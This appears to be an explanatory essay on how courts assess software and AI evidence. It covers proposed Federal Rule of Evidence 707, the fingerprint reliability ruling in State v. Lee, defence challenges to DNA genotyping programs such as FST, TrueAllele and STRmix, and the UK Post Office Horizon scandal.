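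Lawyers already know the hearsay rules, which also apply in civil cases, where the Confrontation Clause gives no protection. But several of the exceptions rest on assumptions about people. Courts admit an "excited utterance" on the theory that a startled person has no time to invent a lie, and that theory doesn't apply to a language model. The exception for routine business records might let in a lot of automated output without anyone examining how the system works. To screen that output properly, a judge would have to ask whether the system is reliable, which is what the rules on expert evidence are for.

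### Gatekeeping under Daubert and Rule 702

Many American courts used to follow *Frye v. United States* (1923), which asks whether experts in the field generally accept a method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the method's reliability themselves. Judges can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been through peer review, how often it gives wrong answers, and what standards govern its use. General acceptance still counts, but it is no longer decisive.

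Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now sets four conditions. The expert's testimony must

1. help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact,
2. rest on sufficient facts or data,
3. be the product of reliable principles and methods, and
4. reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A 2023 amendment added that the side offering the expert must show the court that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. This had been the law for years, but according to Furman's report, many courts had treated the conditions as matters for the jury to weigh. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a method is reliable. Rule 702 requires her to exclude the testimony, but she may well admit it if she asks only whether a reasonable jury could accept the method.

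Rule 702 covers software when an expert witness relies on it, so it applies to a DNA analyst who reports a likelihood ratio of one million. The rule may not apply when no expert testifies. For example, a party could offer the output with only a certificate that it came from the computer, or through a witness who only "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system, as Furman puts it. The case for applying the rule is weaker when the witness knows less about the machine. A company has a similar gap if it reviews its analysts' conclusions carefully but lets anyone paste an AI system's conclusion into a memo without review.

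### The attempt to write a rule for AI evidence

The committee proposed a new Rule 707. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The committee published the draft for comment in August 2025. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the committee heard testimony at two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments.

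Some commenters said there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* reports that the College endorsed the rule because it would stop parties from using AI to get around the safeguards that apply to human experts.

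Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In the January hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, one commenter objected to borrowing "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" and asked for standards written for machines. But with separate standards, courts would apply one test to an AI output presented by an expert and another to the same output offered without an expert, and lawyers would presumably choose whichever was easier to meet.

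The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, raised a more worrying objection in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), arguing that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. This is plausible, since a rule on admitting AI output without an expert may look like permission not to call one. Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time. Others replied that good validation tests could show that a system is reliable without expert testimony.

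The committee redrafted the rule to take account of much of this. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" rather than anything machine-generated, and requires advance notice to the other side. It "ordinarily" requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets the court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It still uses the four conditions from Rule 702, now written out in full. The accompanying note does more to adapt them to machines, and suggests that a judge consider

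- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case,
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances,
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce its output,
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system, and
- whether the opposing party has received the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose.

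If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result. The party offering it can still get it admitted by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This compromise is sensible for a system that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether two photographs show the same person, but it works less well for likelihood ratios, for the reason Roth gave.

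The note also acknowledges that a problem remains after the judge admits the evidence. The jury can't watch anyone cross-examine the AI, so the opposing party may have to rely on its own experts or on examples of contradictory output from the system. The committee suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume something is reliable just because a machine produced it. This instruction, like those on eyewitness memory, might only make jurors more cautious.

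In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee above it, had suggested that technology experts look at the draft first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect.

The committee also had a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Rule 707 requires the party offering AI evidence to prove its reliability from the start, but under Rule 901(c), a party who says that a video is an AI fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then does the other side have to prove that the video is more likely than not authentic. The draft includes the first step because anyone can easily claim that a video is a deepfake. But a party who is right could fail at that step if they have no way to examine the file. The committee has held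 this draft back too, partly because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had ever dealt with a deepfake challenge.

Both drafts were on the agenda for October 2026. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) gave the date as October 15, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* described a symposium on whether the rules were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. On October 16, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta about deepfakes in court. The meeting could not have put Rule 707 into force, because the revised version would need another round of public comment. That round may never happen, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"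 the project. Rule 702 still applies when an expert relies on AI, but the gap remains for AI evidence offered without an expert.

### Long acceptance is not a test

Judges may not apply a gatekeeping rule, particularly to a technique they have admitted all their careers. Fingerprints are the best example. In September 2018, someone burgled the same restaurant in Moorestown, New Jersey, twice. As *NJ Supreme Court Orders Reliability Hearing on Fingerprint Evidence* recounts, investigators could not identify the burglar from the security footage, but they found five fingerprints around the cash register. A database search flagged French Lee as a possible match, and a human examiner then compared the prints.

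Before his trial, Lee asked the judge to exclude the fingerprint evidence, citing two national reports that raised questions about the method. The judge refused without holding a hearing. An appeals court ruled in April 2025 that this was a mistake. Bloomberg Law's *NJ Court Questions Century-old Fingerprint Evidence Protocol* (2025) reports that one of the court's concerns was that examiners might pick false positives from databases. This is a danger because a search of a very large database returns the prints most like the one from the scene. Even if the burglar's prints aren't in the database, someone else's may look rather similar.

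The state took the case to the New Jersey Supreme Court. In its *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (2026), it cited the long consensus among judges and the method's empirical grounding and track record. It saw no reason for an expensive hearing "just to re-establish what is already known". Lee's lawyers argued in their *Supplemental Respondent Brief* (2025) that no New Jersey court had ever examined whether fingerprint evidence is reliable.

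Lee won that argument on June 29, 2026, in *State v. French G. Lee*, a unanimous opinion by Chief Justice Rabner (2026). According to Ankney's *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*, the court held that a judge who faces a substantive challenge to fingerprint testimony must assess its reliability rather than rely on a century of judicial acceptance.

The court did not say that fingerprint evidence is unreliable, and it may well pass the reliability test. But the decision is right that a hundred years of acceptance is weak evidence of reliability. If each judge admits a technique because earlier judges did, a thousand rulings may provide no more evidence than the first one. The state's appeal to a track record is a better argument, but a track record is only evidence of reliability if mistakes would have come to light. People soon notice when a bridge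 falls down, but when an examiner matches a fingerprint to the wrong man, that man goes to prison and the match looks like a success. Similarly, if an AI agent's last fifty reports drew no complaints, that is weak evidence of their accuracy if nobody checked them.

Lee himself has not gained much yet. The court declined to reverse his conviction and sent the reliability question to a special adjudicator for a hearing. Pease, Strauss and Goff (2026), whose law firm represented the Innocence Project in the case, add in *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static* that the court also wants to know whether future juries should get revised instructions.

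## What have defendants found when they examined forensic software?

French Lee was not sure of a hearing on fingerprints until his case reached New Jersey's highest court. Defendants facing DNA software have had such hearings for more than a decade, and in a few cases their experts could run the program or read its source code. In New York, experts found an undisclosed function that discarded data. Defense experts have argued that the code of the two best-known commercial programs might contain serious errors, but they have not shown a court an error that changed a defendant's result. Judges have usually admitted the evidence, and at least one did so after hearing about the New York function in detail.

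### How the software gets its number

A forensic laboratory examines places on the chromosomes, or loci, where people differ in how many times a short piece of DNA repeats. Everyone inherits one version, or allele, of each locus from each parent, and analysts name an allele by its number of repeats. In a strong sample from one person, an analyst can read the two alleles at each locus and compare them with the accused's. A mixture of DNA from more than one person is harder to interpret because nobody can see which allele came from whom. If there is very little DNA, some alleles fail to show up (drop-out) and stray fragments may appear (drop-in).

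Probabilistic genotyping software assigns probabilities to these possibilities. It then calculates the ratio that Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues set out in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019):

likelihood ratio = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the laboratory's data. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the accused contributed to the sample, and Hd is the alternative, usually that an unknown and unrelated person did.

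Suppose a knife handle carries DNA from its owner and one other person. At one locus the owner has alleles 10 and 11, and the sample shows 10, 11, 12 and 14. The accused has 12 and 14. If he contributed, the laboratory should see these four alleles, so the top of the fraction is 1. Suppose also that at this locus, 12s make up 10% of the population's alleles and 14s make up 20%. A random person has that pair with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the ratio is 1 / 0.04 = 25. The program multiplies the ratios from separate loci, and ten loci like this one give a combined ratio of about 95 trillion.

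That number compares two hypotheses. It is not the probability of guilt or the probability that the DNA is his, and it can change enormously if the second hypothesis changes. Suppose the other possible contributor is the accused's brother. A full brother would have the same pair of alleles about a third of the time, so for the same sample, the ratio at this locus falls from 25 to 3, and the ratio for all ten loci falls from 95 trillion to about 56,000.

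Even if the DNA is the defendant's, the ratio doesn't show how it got there. *United States of America v. Tyler Scott Johnston* (2025), a brief filed by the Legal Aid Society and two associations of defense lawyers, points out that people leave DNA through everyday contact, sometimes indirectly, and that it can last for months or years on common surfaces.

Two programs can also give different ratios for the same sample, particularly a faint one. Suppose one person touched a window latch, and only allele 12 shows up at a locus. The accused has a 12 and a 14, so if the DNA is his, the 14 must have dropped out. Program A assumes that each allele has a 10% chance of dropping out. The probability of the data if he left the DNA is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A stranger could have produced the same data in two ways:

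- by having two 12s, at least one of which showed up (0.01 × 0.99), or
- by having one 12 and some other allele that dropped out (0.18 × 0.09).

These add up to about 0.026, so the ratio is about 3.4, which points weakly toward the accused. Program B assumes a 1% chance of drop-out, so its ratio is 0.0099 / 0.0118, or about 0.84, which points weakly away from him. Over five such loci, the combined ratio is about 490 for program A and about 0.4 for program B.

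The two programs differ in an assumption about faint DNA that somebody has to choose, and neither has a bug. In a December 2024 review quoted in the Legal Aid brief, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, wrote that a ratio depends on the evidence available, the statistical models, the hypotheses and the scientist's judgments. A disagreement between two programs therefore doesn't by itself show that either one is broken. An examiner has to find out whether the difference comes from a defensible assumption or from a mistake.

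### The function that New York's laboratory didn't mention

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 cases, starting in April 2011, before replacing it. For years the office refused to let defense experts see the source code, even under a protective order requiring them to keep it confidential.

Defense lawyers first got FST evidence excluded without having the code. After litigation, the office had given them the results of its validation study, which tested FST on DNA mixtures from known people. Legal Aid's experts used these results at a long hearing in Brooklyn that began in 2012. Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases* reports that one expert testified that the office had relied too much on "pristine" samples, which don't resemble degraded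 DNA from crime scenes. Ranajit Chakraborty, who had voted to approve FST as a member of a state panel, testified that he would now vote no. Judge Mark Dwyer excluded the FST evidence in November 2014, but almost all other judges continued to admit FST results.

Meanwhile Clinton Hughes, a Legal Aid lawyer, worked with college interns to write reQBT, an open-source program meant to do the same calculations as FST. His colleague Torres says that they ran it on FST's validation data and in many cases got the same answers. In others the answers differed, and they couldn't find out why, however often they reviewed their own code. Either reQBT had a bug or FST was doing something that the office had not described, and they couldn't tell which without seeing FST's code.

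A federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to hand over the code in June 2016. The defendant, Kevin Johnson, had been staying in an apartment where police found two guns. FST gave ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist, reviewed the code for the defense and found that FST dropped data from its calculations in ways a user might not notice. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before the hearing on it. Johnson still pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 28 months, almost all of which he had already served.

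Caproni's protective order prevented Adams from telling other defendants' lawyers exactly what was wrong. They had to wait until October 2017, when the news organization ProPublica persuaded Caproni to lift the order and published the code.

*People v Burrus* (2023), a later ruling by the Supreme Court, Kings County, a trial court in Brooklyn, explains how the function got into FST. The day after FST went into use, the office learned that the program had produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible. A programmer had accidentally deleted a couple of words from a line of code while making unrelated changes. The office restored the line and added a safeguard. If the alleles seen at a locus made up at least 97% of all alleles at that locus in any of four population groups, FST would give the locus a ratio of 1, effectively ignoring it.

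This could hurt a defendant. Suppose a mixture shows five alleles at a locus, and together they make up 98% of the alleles found there in the population. A man with two of the rare remaining alleles is a poor fit, so the locus is evidence in his favor, but FST left it out. The function could also help a defendant if he had a rare allele that appeared in the mixture.

The office didn't report the change to the state commission that had approved FST, and its published description of the program didn't mention the function. FST gave no warning when it dropped a locus. Two prosecution experts testified in *Burrus* that nobody had tried to hide the function, because comments in the code clearly explained what it did. That's a fair defense against a charge of deceit, but it didn't help defendants, who couldn't read the comments.

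Matthews and colleagues ran the published program with the function on and then off to measure its effect. The function dropped data in 104 of the office's 439 validation mixtures, or 23.7%. The researchers then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. In five of these, the function turned a correct result into a false inclusion, meaning a ratio above 1 for somebody whose DNA wasn't there. It corrected about as many false inclusions, and each version made 23 in total, though not all in the same comparisons.

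The paper concludes from plots of the ratios that the function skewed results toward including innocent people. The office also reports its results in words, such as "limited" or "very strong" support. But in the paper's table of these labels, 43 labels for people who had not contributed moved toward inclusion and 73 moved toward exclusion. This fits the testimony of the prosecution's expert, John Buckleton, who said that the function affected the two sides roughly equally. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Hughes and Adams are co-authors of the paper and Buckleton's colleague James Curran wrote a program on which the office modeled parts of FST.

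So the function probably did little harm on average, but it could still change the result for a particular person, who had no way of finding out.

Courts have disagreed about FST. In *State v. Rochat* (2022), a New Jersey appeals court held that scientists did not generally accept the program and reversed a conviction that carried a life sentence. The judge in *Burrus* heard eight witnesses over nine months, disagreed with *Rochat*, and admitted an FST ratio of 476 million in a murder case from 1980. He said the defense could raise the function in cross-examination. Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now-Defunct DNA Testing Method* reports that a federal appeals court had also upheld the use of FST.

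### TrueAllele: a running copy but no code

New Jersey prosecutors used TrueAllele, software from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, to link Corey Pickett to a fatal 2017 shooting in Jersey City. His lawyers asked for the source code, and the trial judge refused. An appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021. The Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) explains that the ruling allowed an independent expert to examine the code before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence.

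Courts in other states had refused similar requests. According to Criminal Legal News, the New Jersey judges thought those courts had relied too heavily on an early Pennsylvania decision without examining it, which made their rulings a "house of cards". The judges protected the company's secrets with an order that had "teeth", including possible suspension of a lawyer's license and criminal contempt. They also had a brief from the nonprofit Upturn (2020), which argued that programmers can introduce fatal flaws even when the science is sound. The deleted words in FST are a good example.

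*Pickett* settled who could look at the code. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal case in Pennsylvania, defense experts reviewed TrueAllele's code in 2022 under a protective order. The case ended in a guilty plea. One of the experts later testified for Hunter Anderson, whose appeal led to the most detailed ruling so far on what a defendant may examine, the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026).

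Police had found a gun in a bag that also contained Anderson's ID. The state police laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on the gun, so police sent the data to Cybergenetics, where TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion. Before the hearing on whether this was reliable enough for a jury, the defense had access to

- the algorithm, meaning the method that the code is supposed to carry out,
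- a computer running TrueAllele, with the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others from a university laboratory,
- a log of changes to the source code, including bug fixes, and
- the results of five other companies' or laboratories' programs on the same data, all of them similar to TrueAllele's.

Anderson also wanted the source code. In March 2026, the appeals court called his request a "fishing expedition" and held that he didn't need the code, because the defense could already test whether TrueAllele worked as described.

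The best argument for this result is that five other programs gave similar answers, unlike in reQBT, where the same kind of check found disagreement. Programs written by different people are unlikely to share a bug, so a coding error in TrueAllele probably didn't produce the 11.5 trillion. The check still has limits, because Cybergenetics ran it and a mistake in the DNA profiles themselves would affect all six programs.

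The court was also right that the defense offered few specifics. One of its experts testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines of code, which doesn't show that TrueAllele has an error that matters. The expert from *Ellis* had seen some of the code but identified no particular problem in it. He had wanted more access than he got, and the protective order may have limited what he could say, but the court noted that Anderson never asked for permission to reveal more.

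Other parts of the reasoning are weaker. The court said that the defense already had the algorithm, and that source code is "just a compilation of words and programmer syntax" that implements it. But a reviewer reads the code to find out whether it does implement the algorithm, and FST's code did not implement the published method.

The court also accepted that TrueAllele's error rate is very low. A study with Virginia's forensic laboratory had found a false positive rate of 0.005%, and for a ratio as high as Anderson's, the founder of Cybergenetics estimated an error rate of one in 146 trillion. That rate is too low to measure directly. A test that compared a mixture with 27,000 strangers and found no false match would show, with about 95% confidence, only that false matches happen less than once in 9,000 comparisons. The one in 146 trillion figure must therefore come from a statistical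 model, so it is only as reliable as the model and the code, and the defense was questioning both.

The court left the remaining disputes to cross-examination at trial, including the founder's role in writing seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies in evidence. But there was no trial, because Anderson had pleaded guilty after losing the hearing, keeping only the right to appeal. The sentence was 78 months. Pacific Standard reports that few FST cases went to trial either, and defense lawyers said that most defendants with unfavorable results pleaded guilty. For these defendants, the pretrial hearing is the only chance to test the software, so a problem that the judge leaves for the jury may never be examined.

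### STRmix and the unfinished review

STRmix comes from public forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia. In a brief against Paul Caneiro, the State of New Jersey (2025) called STRmix the predominant program of its kind in the United States. Caneiro was accused of killing four members of one family, and two laboratories had used two versions of STRmix on the evidence. The hearing took twelve days, with seven experts for the state and five for the defense.

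The defense argued that the method, the laboratories' use of it and the code were all unreliable. Its computer scientists said that nobody should call STRmix reliable before a comprehensive review of the software. But according to the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), none of those experts had completed such a review for the hearing. They had looked at the supporting documents, "called it lacking, and gone no further". In March 2025 the judge rejected the defense's arguments and found STRmix reliable in general, in both laboratories, and in its use on Caneiro's samples.

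The criticism seems fair, but it has limits. Poor documentation is a reason to look harder at a program, not evidence that any ratio is wrong. An unfinished review doesn't show that the code is sound either, and the judge acknowledged that the state had the burden of proof. The state's experts were developers, early proponents and regular users of STRmix. Somebody without such ties would have to do the full review, but Matthews and colleagues note that poor defendants can rarely afford this kind of adversarial testing.

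Once enough courts have accepted a program, a defendant may not get a hearing. In a 2025 New York decision, a judge denied a hearing to a defendant who argued that scientists do not accept STRmix for DNA mixtures that may come from five or more people.

Tyler Johnston did better that year without attacking the code. The DNA in his case came from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, who wrote the Legal Aid brief, explain in *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* that a federal judge in New York excluded the evidence in March 2025 after a two-day hearing. The sample was unusually complex, the laboratory wasn't equipped for it, and the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed. The judge also found the evidence irrelevant, because nobody disputed that Johnston's DNA was on his own comforter.

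The government appealed, and the Legal Aid brief asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling, arguing that the analyst had compared hypotheses that didn't reflect how few people could have touched the comforter. This is the same problem as with the accused's brother. Even a program with perfect code would have given a misleading ratio, because a person had given it the wrong alternative.

### Does running the software find the errors that matter?

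The cases don't show that more access simply brought more success:

| Case | What the defense examined | What it found | What happened to the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brooklyn hearing on FST (2012–2014) | Validation results | Doubtful assumptions and unrealistic test samples | Judge excluded it |
| *Johnson* (FST) | Source code, under a protective order | Undisclosed function that dropped data | Prosecutors withdrew it |
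| *Ellis* (TrueAllele) | Some source code, under a protective order | No specific error that reached a court | Defendant pleaded guilty |
| *Anderson* (TrueAllele) | Algorithm, running copy, change log | No specific error | Judge admitted it |
| *Caneiro* (STRmix) | Supporting documents, without a full review | Gaps in the documents | Judge admitted it |
| *Johnston* | How the laboratory handled this sample | Limits of the laboratory, missing facts | Judge excluded it; government appealed |

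Prosecutors argue that testing the software on samples with known answers finds the errors that matter, and that reading the code is a distraction. After the *Pickett* ruling, they asked the court to reconsider, saying that the judges had relied on incorrect information. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) summarizes the motion.

This argument has some merit. STRmix's developers (2021), responding to the same ruling, described a coding error that had affected some results in a group of 60 cases. Laboratory analysts discovered it while using the program. The developers say the changes were minor and that the laboratories made them before the cases reached court. In New York, the office found the deleted words after the program gave a negative ratio, which is impossible and can be recognized as an error without reading the code.

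Most wrong answers don't look impossible, and, as Roth pointed out, testers have no correct ratio to compare with the program's. FST also passed a performance check that the office ran after adding the function, using 1,246 people who had not contributed. The office concluded that the program was working properly, and it was, in the sense that it rarely included the wrong people. But no one outside the office could have learned from the check that FST no longer followed its published method.

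Tests also miss problems that arise only in unusual cases. A flaw that affects one sample in 10,000 has about a 4% chance of turning up in a set of 439. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's highest court made the manufacturer Draeger disclose the code of its breath-testing machine, the Alcotest 7110. The *Pickett* opinion, published by New Jersey Courts, says that outside analysts found significant errors. One of them could distort the reported alcohol level only when the machine took a third breath sample. Someone reading the code can notice such an error without triggering it.

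The court still accepted the Alcotest, with conditions. In 2012, after experts examined the code of another machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, Minnesota's highest court upheld its alcohol readings but required other evidence in some cases where the machine had rejected a breath sample as too small. In both states the review led to a narrow correction, and courts could keep using the machine for most drivers. That is a good result for a code review, and it suggests that disclosure threatens sound evidence less than manufacturers fear.

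A reviewer reading code can easily find a flaw without knowing whether it matters. Adams could see that FST dropped data, but not how often this would change a result. Matthews and colleagues found out by running 28,000 comparisons, which they could do only because they had the code and could switch the function off. The investigation of FST worked because the methods supported each other. Hughes's copy gave a reason to suspect the program, Adams found a function that departed from the published method, and the later tests measured its effect. The prosecution is right about that last step, but without the code, the defense would not have known what to test.

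Who runs the tests also matters. In 2016, a US presidential council of science advisers recommended that validation studies of this software include researchers with no stake in the outcome. NIST's final report in 2024 still found too little public data for an outside assessment, though it dropped its earlier draft's concern about the lack of accepted criteria for difficult mixtures. In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit nevertheless found peer review and general acceptance sufficient. It also refused to include computer scientists in the relevant scientific community, so the views of the people best placed to find a bug did not count toward general acceptance.

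## What happens when nobody can rebut the computer?

Defendants who challenged DNA software usually had an expert, and a few got to see the code. The people who ran Britain's local post offices mostly had neither, and English courts presumed that the computer was right. Many of the losses reported by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had never happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

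### How a bug became a debt

A sub-postmaster runs a branch under a contract with the Post Office. Every four or five weeks she has to count the branch's cash and compare it with Horizon's figure. Suppose she starts with £10,000, takes in £40,000 and pays out £38,000, so she should have £12,000. If a fault makes Horizon record a £2,000 deposit twice, the screen will show £14,000 and she will seem to have lost £2,000.

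The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) explains how little a subpostmistress could do about a shortfall she disputed in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. She could make up the difference with her own money or "settle centrally", which meant paying the Post Office later, although the name suggests a way to raise a dispute. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect testified that this was deliberate. She could ring a helpline, but Horizon didn't record the dispute. If she refused to complete the accounts on Horizon's figures, she couldn't open for the next period. The Post Office later argued in court that accounts completed in this way were settled, as if she had freely agreed to them.

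Prosecutors often charged sub-postmasters with both theft and false accounting. According to the inquiry, defense lawyers would have advised that admitting false accounting gave their clients a much better chance of staying out of prison. As in the DNA cases, people who pleaded guilty never got to test the software's figures at trial.

### A presumption that only the other side could rebut

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section in 1997. It thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed section 69 without replacing it, and the courts went back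 to presuming that a computer was working properly. The Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches at about the same time.

The presumption is rebuttable. As the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, if the accused can show that the software may not have been working, the other side has to prove that it was. This sounds fair, but the accused needs evidence of a fault before she can make anyone prove there wasn't one. Fraser's findings show where that evidence was:

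| Question | What the sub-postmaster had | What the Post Office or Fujitsu had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What transactions did the branch make? | Logs for 42 days (later 60), which she could print on till rolls | The Post Office's own copy of the data |
| Which keys did someone press? | Nothing reliable | Audit data, which the Post Office could request from Fujitsu, sometimes for a fee |
| Had other branches had the same problem? | Nothing | Fujitsu's incident reports and its Known Error Log |
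| Had anyone changed the account remotely? | Nothing; the change could look like her own | Fujitsu's access records, which did not exist before 2009 and until July 2015 showed only log-ons and log-offs |

Audit data from Fujitsu, the company that supplied and ran Horizon, could settle a dispute, as it did for a sub-postmaster in Lepton, Yorkshire, in 2012. The Post Office's usual data showed that he had reversed a £76.09 bill payment, and he was made to pay that amount. He denied reversing it and brought in a forensic accountant. When a Fujitsu engineer consulted the audit data, it showed that he was right. But few people would hire a forensic accountant over £76, and Fraser points out that if he had paid without disputing it, nobody would have discovered the mistake.

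Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* describes an early case in which an expert reported problems with Horizon, and the Post Office paid the sub-postmaster and made her sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next person to blame Horizon therefore couldn't use the expert's findings. Around the same time, Lee Castleton refused to pay an unexplained shortfall of £35,000. The Post Office spent more than £300,000 suing him and bankrupted him.

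Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly requested disclosure before a court sent her to prison. In an internal Post Office message published by Computer Weekly, the sender complained about those requests and celebrated the team's success in destroying "every single suggestion made by the defence". Those suggestions were easy to defeat because the defense couldn't get the records that would support them. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in April 2021.

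These people met only the first of the four conditions for a contestable claim, since they knew about the shortfall. They could not test the figure because they lacked access to the error records. The Post Office was not a neutral decision-maker, because it demanded the money, investigated them and, in England and Wales, prosecuted them. A criminal court was neutral, but it started from the presumption.

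### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

Some Fujitsu employees had found before the launch that Horizon could show losses that weren't real. The inquiry also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known this. Yet throughout the life of Horizon's first version, which ran until 2010, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

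Fujitsu was more candid about faults in its own files. In February 2006 one of its support staff wrote that a problem had "been around for years" and affected a number of branches most weeks. In other files, staff debated whether to tell the Post Office or the sub-postmasters about faults. Fujitsu sometimes closed a case with a code for user error even after an investigation had ruled that out. Anyone who later counted those codes would have concluded that Horizon was rarely at fault.

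Fujitsu staff could also insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. Michael Rudkin, a sub-postmaster, saw this done on a visit to Fujitsu and objected. Computer Weekly reports that an auditor arrived the next day and told him his branch was £44,000 short. A court later convicted his wife of theft over further shortfalls, but her conviction has since been overturned.

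In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, read a blog post about a convicted sub-postmaster and asked for a point-by-point report. A colleague called for an urgent review, then told people to "stand down" later that day. The Post Office redacted its reasons for the change from the emails it gave the court. That month its board approved a strategy paper saying its IT was not fit for purpose, while its solicitors wrote to the sub-postmasters' lawyers that investigations consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in branches.

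### How the group litigation got at the records

Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, and about 555 others sued the Post Office together. None of them could have paid alone for a case on this scale, and each had seen only a small part of how Horizon behaved. Fraser held a separate trial in 2019 on whether the system was reliable.

The Post Office disclosed 517,965 documents, but some records were hard to use and others came too late. It listed 19,842 software changes in a spreadsheet that Fraser called "almost wholly unusable" and asked the claimants to pick the ones they wanted to see. Its lawyers had earlier told the court, relying on Fujitsu, that the Known Error Log contained nothing relevant to bugs. This was false. The Post Office also said that earlier versions of the log's entries no longer existed, but about 5,000 of them turned up after the trial, too late for either side's expert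 to use.

Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, searched the incident reports and error log for faults that had affected branches. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, reasoned from Horizon's overall reliability to individual branches. The Post Office's lawyer suggested to Coyne that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money in the accounts through a bug.

Even if Horizon was almost always right, that would not show how likely a reported shortfall was to be real. Suppose branches complete 100,000 accounts in a year. A bug creates a large false shortfall in 50 of them, and someone steals a large sum in another 50. Horizon is then right 99.95% of the time, but half of the large shortfalls it reports are false. Fraser similarly insisted that the question was how likely Horizon was to be the cause once a shortfall had appeared. An AI system that is almost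 always right raises the same difficulty if its overseer investigates only surprising results, because those are the most likely to be mistakes.

By the end of the trial, even Worden accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. Coyne argued that there were more, and Fraser largely agreed with him.

Cross-examination helped here too, probably because the claimants' lawyers had specific claims to ask about. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, had described how staff changed branch accounts remotely. Fujitsu's witnesses had accepted that he was right by the time they gave evidence, and the chief architect confirmed that an inserted transaction could look like the sub-postmaster's own. The Post Office had called the architect as a witness, but his evidence did so much damage that it criticized his accuracy in its closing submissions.

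The Post Office's answer to individual complaints was weaker. Adrees Latif, who had trained other sub-postmasters, testified that £2,000 disappeared from Horizon when he transferred it between two terminals. A Post Office witness replied, in effect, that this couldn't have happened if he had followed the correct steps. Latif's account closely resembled a known bug. Fraser compared the Post Office's attitude to maintaining that the earth is flat.

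The judgment of December 2019 found a material risk that Horizon had caused branch shortfalls at any time between 2000 and 2017. It didn't decide who had lost what. Both experts agreed the version in use since 2017 was much better, although Williams says evidence to the inquiry has cast some doubt on this. The claimants finally had the records, an expert who could use them, and a judge who would act on the expert's findings. Roll's willingness to speak also mattered, because poor record-keeping meant documents alone might never have revealed the full extent of remote access.

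### Why the presumption has lasted

In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions. Computer Weekly's *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal is reason enough* reports that the judges called the prosecutions an "affront to the conscience of the court". Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024, so most of those convicted didn't have to prove anything about Horizon themselves.

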